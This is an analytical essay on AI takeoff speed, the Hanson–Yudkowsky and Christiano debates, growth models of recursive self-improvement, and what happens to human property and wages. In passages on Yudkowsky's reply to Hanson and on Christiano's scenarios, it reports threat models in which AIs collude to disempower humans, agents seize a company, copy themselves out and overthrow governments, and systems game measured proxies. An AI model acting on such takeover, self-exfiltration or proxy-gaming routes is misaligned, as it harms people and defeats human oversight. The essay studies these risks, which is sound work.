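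Yudkowsky answered that AIs able to inspect one another's code could just as easily agree to exclude humans. Hanson's models don't rule this out, because they show only that selfish agents can keep a legal system going, not that the system must include members who produce nothing and can't defend themselves.

Hanson argued in IEEE Spectrum that nobody fears short people will murder tall people in their sleep, because short and tall people trade, make friends and marry. Wars happen mostly between nations or ethnic groups that live apart, so he thought robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate anyone.

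Hanson's post "Two Visions of Heritage" gives the broader reason. Hanson saw history as a steady accumulation of useful things, from the design of cells to the habits of farmers and industrial workers. He expected emulations and AIs to inherit most of this and add to it. In his telling of Yudkowsky's story, a small team of geniuses builds a machine that reinvents everything from scratch and keeps only what its makers told it to love. Yudkowsky rejected the description and asked what in Hanson's future would be good if hardly anyone in it valued what people value now. Hanson did expect values to change. For example, he thought emulations might be only mildly upset about dying if many recent copies of them were still alive.

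### What happens to wages and property

Hanson pictured jobs as a landscape and machines as a rising sea. When machines take over a task, they also raise the value of related tasks still above water. Cars lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands and raised the pay of machinists and designers. So far the gains have been larger than the losses. That could change if the sea reached a wide plateau, where a small rise would cover a huge number of jobs. Emulations would produce such a plateau, because they would be about as good as people at nearly everything.

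Competition among copies would push their wages down to the cost of a tiny body, a little space and a few watts of power, which is far less than a human needs to live on. Some people might still find work serving rich customers who want to be served by humans. IEET's *Next Big Thing* quotes Hanson's view that people with shares in the firms that made the machines would get very rich, while those with only their labour might not survive.

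Hanson expected the wealth of people who own land, or businesses that build, maintain or supply machines, to grow about as fast as the economy. If the economy doubles every month, it grows about 4,000-fold in a year, and $10,000 invested in those assets becomes about $41 million. The same money in a bond bought earlier at 5% becomes $10,500. Owners of computers could also earn rent from the brain emulations that run on them, though each computer would lose value quickly as better ones came out. Hanson thought that even a small part of the new wealth would let a human live comfortably somewhere, but probably not in the emulations' cities, where rents would be extremely high.

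"Two Visions of Heritage", written the same year, is less favorable to owners. Hanson argued there that a legal system that gave most future income to a few "ancients" from the human era would not be enforced, just as nobody today could enforce a claim to own every word and charge for its use. Limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, probably would be enforced, to keep the peace. The ancients would receive a tiny fraction of future income, which he thought would still be plenty. They would keep comfortable purchasing power but lose nearly all of their share of total wealth. Yudkowsky asked how a poor majority of AIs would get rid of the old legal system, and Hanson said he would consider writing a post about it. This gap is important because AIs strong enough to cancel the large claims could presumably cancel the small ones too.

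### After language models

Hanson had guessed that emulations would take two to six decades and arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, but language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, arrived instead. In September 2019 he still told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That forecast now looks badly wrong. He had relied on experienced researchers' sense of how far they had to go, and saw the boom of the 2010s as much like earlier ones. His claim that progress comes in small steps could still be true, since small steps can follow each other quickly.

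Hanson was more accurate about what an AI would need. In 2008 he told Yudkowsky that good reasoning rules would not get an AI very far, and that it would need to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". He had in mind something like Cyc, a database of common-sense facts entered mostly by hand. Cyc did not lead to human-level AI, but language models inherit far more human content by learning from what people have written. Much of that writing is available to any laboratory, which supports his expectation of several competitors.

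Hanson's growth argument also depends little on whether the machines are emulations. In 2008 he said that it needed only machines that could do most important mental tasks as well as people. He later planned to extend his emulation analysis to ordinary AI software, according to a grant document from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. He would study a world in which no one actor dominates the making or use of such software. That would help show what a shared transition looks like, but it takes for granted that no one will dominate, which Yudkowsky disputed.

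The social side of the argument applies less well to language models. An emulation would be a copy of a particular person, with human feelings and a lifetime of living under human law. A language model learns from people but isn't a copy of any of them, so its makers have less reason to expect it to care about what people care about. Wages may also fall at different times in different occupations. Emulations would match people at nearly every task at about the same time, whereas language models are much better at some tasks than at others and could undercut workers in some occupations years before the rest.

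Since 2023 Hanson has restated his case so that it no longer depends on emulations. In *AI Risk Again*, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he wrote that AI would probably cause the next growth mode, perhaps through emulations "but perhaps also in more alien forms". He thought a decade-long transition would leave plenty of time for ordinary software testing to reveal AIs that behaved badly. But most of the growth would come near the end of that decade, and he added that an even faster mode might plausibly follow within a year or two.

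Hanson based this analysis on a historical pattern of business ventures and innovations being small compared with the world economy. He concluded that people should mostly save their resources until they know more about future AI, or work on better ways of controlling the ventures that already exist. *Linkpost What Are Reasonable AI Fears by Robin Hanson 2023* quotes a more detailed version, where he says that very sudden advances, technologies that improve many abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time are each quite rare. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three occurring together would be one in a thousand. A commenter there pointed out that an ability to self-improve would probably make progress sudden as well. If a broad technology always brought a sudden advance, the chance would rise to one in a hundred.

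In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), a Quillette essay for a general audience, Hanson argued that most fears about AI are fears of losing at familiar economic and political games. People who expect a conflict unite and refuse to trade with the other side, but in the last few centuries they have usually done better by drawing their enemies into trade. Those enemies generally had something to sell, however. Shulman had pointed out in 2008 that a ruling group loses its selfish reasons to tolerate outsiders, such as trading with them or taxing them, once their labour is worth less than it costs to keep them alive. People who could no longer earn would have only their property to offer, and it would be worth something only while the AIs accepted that it was theirs.

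## The case for a fast but continuous takeoff with several leaders

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano shares Hanson's expectation that many firms and countries will take part in the transition, and Yudkowsky's fear that humans will lose control during it. A worse version of a machine usually comes before a good one because it is easier to build. In *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that a somewhat worse version of a world-changing AI would change the world almost as much. If a laboratory could raise $100 billion to train an AI capable of taking over the world, somebody could almost certainly have raised $50 billion six months earlier to train one that merely transformed the economy, and would have made enormous profits in the meantime.

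Christiano thought most technologies had followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of British output, which rose smoothly through the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo, Bitcoin and the Wright brothers' aeroplane as sudden leaps. Either list is easy to extend, so the examples don't settle much.

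### Why "slow" means more change earlier

By Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. He expected annual growth to reach about 50% before it reached 100%, probably by a few years.

Suppose superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, arrives in 2040. If the takeoff is fast, 2039 looks much like any other year. If it is slow in Christiano's sense, weaker AIs have been transforming the economy for years by then, so superintelligence appears in a world that is already very strange.

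Yudkowsky thought this way of putting it was disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence to arrive later as well. Christiano was timing the large changes relative to the arrival of superintelligence. An investor would measure from today, and might have to wait longer for those changes if the takeoff is slow.

The test also guarantees less warning than it seems to. Output could grow by 3% a year for three years and by 83% in the fourth, making a complete four-year doubling. If it then doubled in the fifth year, the takeoff would count as slow, even though growth had looked unusual for only one year beforehand.

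### Whether the economy could use a weaker AI

In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky argued that most of the economy could not absorb a slightly clever AI because of regulation. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and the remaining time was spent getting permission to sell it. He thought regulation also accounted for most of the cost of aircraft and medical technology, and that building houses was more or less illegal. Bitcoin, his example of an exception, grew because it could ignore regulators, whereas a slightly better version of earlier digital money would have failed because governments had already banned that kind of thing. He argued that an AI could not change much until it was clever enough to get around governments, and that by then it would be clever enough to overthrow them.

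Christiano answered that a weaker AI could help people make things such as solar panels, robots, computer chips, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. He expected some places to refuse to build them, but thought it unlikely that the whole world would. AI also wouldn't have to reach every business. Google was already about 1% of the American economy, and he imagined that it and its peers might grow to 10–20%.

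He expected several leaders mainly because he expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars. When people spend that much money looking for improvements, somebody has usually found the easy ones already. He explained AlphaGo's leap by saying that individual programmers had written most Go programs until a large laboratory took an interest. A newcomer could not make a similar leap in a field where large laboratories were already competing.

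Yudkowsky replied that money often goes to the wrong projects. When about fifteen people built AlphaGo, plenty of others were spending on software, but no other team of that size with a large company behind it was trying to build the same thing. He argued that a trillion-dollar AI industry could likewise overlook the one design that mattered. Christiano did not believe there would be such a design. If a system could "foom" in a day, he said, a system from years earlier could have done it in a month, so the slower takeoff would have happened first.

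Yudkowsky also asked how the chip designer Nvidia could charge ten times what its chips cost to make if competition was supposed to erode leads. Christiano said the market had been too small for rivals to bother with, and predicted that the markup would not last. He had already bet on this by moving most of his Nvidia holding into other chip companies. Those companies had risen 50% over the previous year and Nvidia 70%, so he had lost that bet, but he liked it even more for the following year.

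Christiano and Yudkowsky spent the most time on Yudkowsky's chimpanzee comparison. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so an easy improvement could go unused for millions of years. AI companies want useful products and would adopt such an improvement at once. Scott Alexander compares the chimpanzees to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales jump suddenly when it finally does, but a company that cared about profit would have had one from the start.

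Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution selected humans for chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, not for building nuclear reactors, yet the resulting brain turned out to be capable of physics. He argued that some small change to a mind must therefore bring a very large gain. Alexander came to think the comparison should not be given much weight. It shows that such changes exist, but not whether companies would reach one in a single step or in twenty.

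Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on. The best candidate was whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any disaster. Christiano thought this very likely, and Yudkowsky said he would take it as a sign that Christiano was right. World output has not grown that fast in any year since, but Yudkowsky could not have won the bet until the world ended, and they never settled its terms.

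### How a smooth curve can end abruptly

Christiano also expected AI to speed up AI research, but he thought AIs would overtake human researchers when they were about as fast as humans, not a million times faster. Humans and AIs together would then make progress about twice as fast as humans alone. In 2021 he suggested that the next doubling of research speed might take six months and the one after that three.

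If the first doubling took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, all of them would fit into a single year, since 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on never adds up to more than 12 months. Progress would still be continuous, with each AI coming after a slightly weaker one, but by the final month it would be far too fast for anyone to follow.

Yudkowsky therefore thought that calling takeoff "continuous" conceded very little. He said that an hour before the Chicago reactor started its chain reaction, there was a reactor almost ready to start one. Likewise, an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it, but perhaps only by a month. Christiano's view required a gap long enough for the mediocre AI to be used in the wider economy. He gave a 10–20% chance to the more extreme kind of takeoff that Yudkowsky imagined.

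### Losing control gradually

In a continuous takeoff, people can see what is coming, test AIs slightly below human level, and get governments involved before the situation becomes desperate. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that such a takeoff might be the safest way to reach human-level AI, particularly if it starts soon. One disadvantage, Alexander notes, is that the outcome would depend on ordinary political and economic competition, and nobody could steer it.

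Christiano never thought that a continuous takeoff would necessarily be safe. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he worried that machine learning would make people much better at getting whatever they can measure, which is often not what they want. For example, a fund that rewards its AI managers for reported profits may get higher reported profits without higher actual profits. He also worried that training might produce systems that try to expand their own influence, and that these systems could come to dominate and then cause sudden breakdowns. He doubted that a catastrophe would start with one malicious AI taking its makers by surprise.

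On the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to go back. AIs would be doing almost everything in the world, and they would want things to stay as they were. It would be hard to say exactly when humans had lost control.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, from the later point at which AIs are visibly in charge. Between the two, an owner might notice nothing wrong. They would still be registered as a shareholder, and their dividends would arrive on time because the AIs running the companies would not yet have a reason to stop paying them.

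### Christiano's warnings in November 2026

Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026, shortly after he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his opening claim that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AIs pursuing their own goals would run the world as humans do now, and anyone who objected would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He thought much of the risk lay further out, but saw a meaningful risk within six to twelve months.

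A week later, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly worse than 10% if developers went ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI.

In the passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano's main short-term worry was that AIs were doing more and more of the work of developing AI. He saw very little chance that the transition would look smooth. In the scenario he described, as Häggström (2026) summarises it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a swarm of AI agents inside one company takes control of it and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure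 and overthrow the government. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AIs had produced in about a month, and to measurements of faster progress inside Anthropic.

This is hard to reconcile with his 2018 forecast about the economy. World output was still growing at an ordinary rate in November 2026. If superintelligence arrived within a year and doubled world output the year after, there would have been no four-year doubling before it, and the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test. Progress in AI ability could still have been continuous, with each system only somewhat better than the last. But the economy would have behaved much more as Yudkowsky expected, and owners would have had hardly any boom to invest in.

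Well-informed people disagree about the timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than even odds that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, also a researcher, gave about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. These numbers are personal judgements, and the gap between them reflects how little anyone knows. Even a 20% chance is high for an event that could determine ownership across the whole economy.

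Christiano was more worried because there were several leaders. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that in Toronto he described a race to the bottom in which each developer keeps going because someone else will if it doesn't. He thought one of the most likely routes to disaster was for the United States to decide that further development was unsafe after an adversary had obtained the technology. Intruders he called extremely unsophisticated had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He therefore wanted laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which he thought would take at least months and possibly a year. He admitted few people shared this view. Theft would spread the technology among more powers, as Hanson expected leaks to do, but it would also make it harder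 for any of them to stop.

### Property in a transition of a few years

Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink humans would treat them, and about how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. This disagreement is separate from the one about dates, because someone could accept either's dates and expect AIs to seize human property or to leave it alone.

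In an online discussion of Hanson's views, a commenter who expected a takeoff of a few years recalled that Hanson had also said it would last only a couple of years. The commenter asked why, then, Hanson was so confident that power would be widely spread, that AIs would respect property rights throughout, and that humans could retire peacefully. The commenter gave at most an 80% chance that several groups would be competing, and thought that even then the AIs would very likely cooperate to disempower humans. Colonial powers fought one another constantly, and so did the members of individual conquistador expeditions, but this made little difference to the people they conquered.

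Hanson has since spoken of a transition lasting about a decade, though with most of the growth near the end, so the question still applies to him. Part of his case doesn't depend on speed. If AIs need courts to settle disputes among themselves, they need them whether the transition takes two years or fifty. But he also argued that people and machines who live, trade and work together have little reason to fight, and those ties take time to form. In a two-year takeoff, which is shorter than some commercial lawsuits, the AIs deciding whether to honour a human's shares might be only a few months old and might never have needed anything from a human owner.

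## Can AI research that feeds on itself run away?

The research doublings Christiano describes get ever shorter only if each improvement brings the next one sooner. But each improvement also uses up some of the easy ideas, which delays the next one. Economists had an equation for these two opposing effects long before anyone applied it to AI, and many recent papers on recursive self-improvement start from it.

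### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 as a model of how research drives growth. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it like this:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. For AI, A usually stands for software efficiency, meaning how much useful work a program does with a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

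The exponent λ (lambda) allows for crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Researchers often duplicate each other's work, so economists usually put λ below 1. At 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the staff to double its speed. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. Every time A doubles, the growth rate the same staff can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β, so it halves if β is 1. A laboratory therefore has to keep hiring to hold its growth rate steady.

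Now suppose AI does all the research. The number of AI researchers that a laboratory can run is its computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its software, so L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = k × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

Here k equals δ × C^λ, which stays constant as long as the laboratory gets no new chips. When A doubles, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Ideas also get harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, then p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and growth runs away. If β is larger, each doubling takes longer. If λ and β are equal, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential.

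The letter r has different meanings in these papers. Ord uses it for the exponent p, while GovAI uses it for the ratio λ/β, the "returns to research effort". The two quantities are easy to confuse because both pass 1 at the same point, but they usually differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the returns are 2 and p is 1.3. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the returns are still 2, but p is 1.5 and growth speeds up much faster.

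Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before.

| p | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 16 days | 40 months | 41 months |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times as long | 6.4 months | 90 months | 179 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 12 months | 120 months | No limit |
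| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 42 months | 242 months | No limit |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If p is 1.5, the first ten doublings take 40 months, and in the model infinitely many more fit into the next six weeks. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects this to happen literally. Something the model leaves out, such as a physical limit, will stop the curve from going vertical.

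Christiano's doublings, each half as long as the last, correspond to a p of 2. The equation supports Yudkowsky's stall-or-explode view over the very long run, since the pace stays steady forever only if p is exactly 1. But at a p of 1.1, the tenth doubling takes more than half as long as the first, and the first ten take seven and a half years in total if the first takes one year. People could therefore follow the growth at a wider range of p values than Yudkowsky suggested.

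The speed at the start can matter as much as the exponent. If the first doubling took one month instead of 12, the first ten would take only 20 months at a p of 0.8, even though growth would be slowing the whole time. Automation could plausibly cause such a large jump. GovAI estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. In one test, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. GovAI puts the range at 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that AIs as good as expert researchers would cost about as much to run as today's.

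### What past research suggests about the returns

Nobody can yet measure λ and β for research done entirely by AI, so the estimates come from research done by people. If the efficiency of some kind of software has grown at a steady rate while the number of researchers has also grown, the extra researchers must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The returns, λ/β, then equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of the research workforce. For example, if efficiency doubles every year and the workforce doubles every two years, the returns are 2.

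Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared efficiency gains in several kinds of software with the growth in the number of human researchers in each field. For image recognition, they used OpenAI's finding that the computing power needed to run a leading system at a fixed level of performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, which means efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They concluded that the returns were probably above 1. If so, the first AIs able to do all of AI research could produce far more advanced ones within months, without any new chips.

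Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts their range at 1 to 4 and lists it alongside other estimates. These include one from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and one for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

| Source | Type of software | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
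|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but three of the five ranges include values at which growth would fade. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill themselves called the evidence suggestive but highly uncertain. They thought the data were weak and the models were wrongly specified.

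GovAI lists several reasons for caution about these estimates. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, so their count depends on how the field is defined. Computing power also grew very quickly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low. They also measure the cost of training an AI, whereas the number of AIs that can do research depends on the cost of running them.

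GovAI averages Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so p is 1.39. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, progress would be more than ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Less than two months later, the equation predicts infinite efficiency, so it can't stay accurate for much longer.

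A λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 1 and the returns stay the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, which is slower but still worrying. The projection therefore depends much more on whether the returns are above 1 than on λ.

### Chips, training runs and the work left for people

The simple equation also leaves out the chips researchers need to test their ideas, because it treats AI labour as the only input to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took 10%. A million AI researchers with enough chips to test a thousand ideas might not get much further than a thousand researchers with the same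 chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether extra researchers can make up for scarce chips. In their baseline model, extra researchers can. In their other model, which accounts for how large leading AI systems have become, chips and researchers are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. The two models give opposite answers about whether a software-only intelligence explosion is possible.

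The disagreement is about how large experiments have to be. If small tests show what will work in a large model, laboratories can use fewer chips. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, GovAI thinks the available data rule out an explosion from software alone. Better algorithms don't solve this by themselves. Each experiment needs less computing, but the laboratory can also train a more powerful model on the same chips, and its experiments then have to grow too. Researchers can already predict some results from very small tests, though, and AI might get better at such predictions.

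Some ideas also work well only at a large scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones with little. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the number of chips. Even a brilliant automated laboratory would then have to wait for more data centres before it could use the algorithms it discovered.

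Training takes time as well as chips. The largest runs can last three months or more, and a better AI can't start work until its training is finished. Eth and Davidson point out that more efficient algorithms could shorten the runs. Laboratories can also keep improving one model after its main training instead of starting again, though nobody knows how much time either method can save.

People may also have to keep doing some of the work. Suppose AI does 90% of research tasks instantly and at no cost. The staff can all move to the remaining 10%, so each of those tasks gets ten times as many people. If every task is indispensable, research output can rise at most tenfold. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such tasks "weak links" in the title of a 2026 paper, and Tadepalli's model of AI research has a similar structure.

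The ceiling is much higher if researchers can do more of one task to make up for less of another. In Tadepalli's model, the most that research output can be multiplied by is:

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here α (alpha) is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ (sigma) measures how easily one task can replace another. If α is 90% and σ is 0, the ceiling is ten, as before. At Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61, it is about 370. The same 10% of human work could therefore be a severe bottleneck or barely noticeable, depending on σ. Tadepalli took the 0.61 from a broader model of AI and the economy, so it isn't a measurement of AI research.

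The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on how many tasks it does, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. A high score on one type of task gives only part of this information.

Some problems have to be solved in order, which slows even fully automated research. In the standard equation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether they go from ten to twenty or from one billion to two billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because a laboratory can divide a problem into only so many useful pieces. The paper still argues that automated research would probably cause a technological explosion.

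### Why a vertical curve needs shorter and shorter rounds

Training time affects the shape of the curve as well as its speed. The equation treats improvement as continuous, so a slightly better AI immediately does slightly better research. In practice, an AI has to finish an improvement before anyone can use it. Ord calls the length of one improvement cycle the generation time, a term from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

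Ord proves that ability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the gains add up without limit and the time each generation takes shrinks towards zero so quickly that the total time is finite. He illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The faster computers let them double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

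Rounds of research can keep getting shorter without causing a runaway. Suppose the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. It takes 83 rounds to pass five years and more than 12,000 to pass ten. The total time grows without limit, so only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date.

If each round has a minimum length, the curve can't become vertical, however much each round achieves. A laboratory that needs at least three months per round gets at most four rounds a year. Growth can still be extraordinarily fast. If p is 2 and each round adds A² to A, then A rises from 10 to 110, then to 12,210, then to about 149 million. This sequence eventually overtakes every exponential, but A is finite on every date. The continuous equation can't produce such growth, because its curve becomes vertical for any p above 1. Ord thinks runaway growth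 would normally take this faster-than-exponential but finite form once each round takes time.

Doubling times alone can't show whether AI research that feeds on itself will run away. Software that quadruples in efficiency every three months has a doubling time of six weeks, but its generation time, the length of one round of improvement, is three months. If the gain per round keeps rising, the doubling time can fall towards zero while the generation time stays the same, and efficiency still won't become infinite in a finite time.

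Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time each round of AI improvement takes can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite its scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools) in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly unless the model itself improves. Better training methods take months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential once they can get no shorter, and finally level off.

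*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents another model in which the length of the development cycle limits acceleration once research is very productive. When the model includes several developers, improvements they share can set off acceleration across the whole field even if no developer could sustain it alone. A runaway could therefore be shared, as Hanson would expect, although it could also multiply the value of a small lead.

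Self-improvement could still be fast and dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, laboratories would make a decade of progress every year. Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a vertical curve, because that depends on what happens all the way up. For example, ability could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after without the curve ever becoming vertical.

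### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

The standard equation also treats many weak researchers as equal to a few excellent ones. Tadepalli notes that, by that logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research an AI does with a given amount of computing power on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still have to do slow down the rest, and if only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. Runaway growth requires both to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one can't make up for too little progress in the other.

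Tadepalli combines several estimates to find that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. For capability, Tadepalli uses the growth in the length of tasks that AIs can complete, together with data on how long different tasks take people, and gets returns of 3.45.

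Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which could make the true chance lower, and AIs with better research judgement than any human, which could make it higher. The most useful thing to learn would be how fast efficiency is improving, which alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty in the simulations.

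Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into three links: better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. They describe each link by an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. After adjusting for how much harder new ideas become to find, they multiply the elasticities. If the product is above 1, the loop can keep accelerating without more people or chips.

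They found almost no evidence on how much a more capable AI adds to research effort, so they worked out how much it would have to add. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. Even if all of that gain came over those 16 points, their productivity would have risen by only about 9% a point. At 15% a point, they would be more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, but also that each point now adds more than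 it used to. Newer measurements of speed-ups inside laboratories are therefore important, because an average since early 2025 could hide a recent rise.

The loop might also pass the threshold only for a while. If a program uses its chips at 50% efficiency, for example, perfect code can at most double its speed. AI might make rapid progress on a few problems like this and then slow down once it has solved them. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

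Even a lasting acceleration could be narrow. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Those skills may be enough to keep improving algorithms but not to run a hospital or build a house. AI could then improve rapidly on research benchmarks while the economy, and the income from most people's investments, changed much less.

### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

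So far we have assumed that the number of chips is fixed. That is reasonable for a few months, but over several years better AI could also design better chips, help factories make more of them, and earn the money to pay for both.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback loops to the standard model. Progress in one field of research can help others, and higher output can pay for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if none of them could do so alone. In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of research in other fields, and the model still reaches infinite growth within six years. Tasks that AI can't yet do hold research back, but they don't change this result if automation spreads quickly enough, because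 fewer of them remain each year.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain an acceleration by itself: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology, and 80% for making more chips. These are judgements, but they suggest that the slower loops are more dependable. Changing software can take minutes, while building a chip factory takes years.

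The loops also differ in how much they need other people's property. A software explosion could happen inside one company's existing data centres before most investors knew about it. An acceleration that depends on chip production needs land, power stations, factories and many suppliers, so the owners of these would have something to sell during it.

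## What has been measured so far in laboratories and the economy

An explosion that began with software would show up first inside the companies that build AI. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let outsiders look for signs of one inside the company. They published their findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems.

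### Anthropic's doubled pace

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between mid-August and late October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power, staffing and the company's use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

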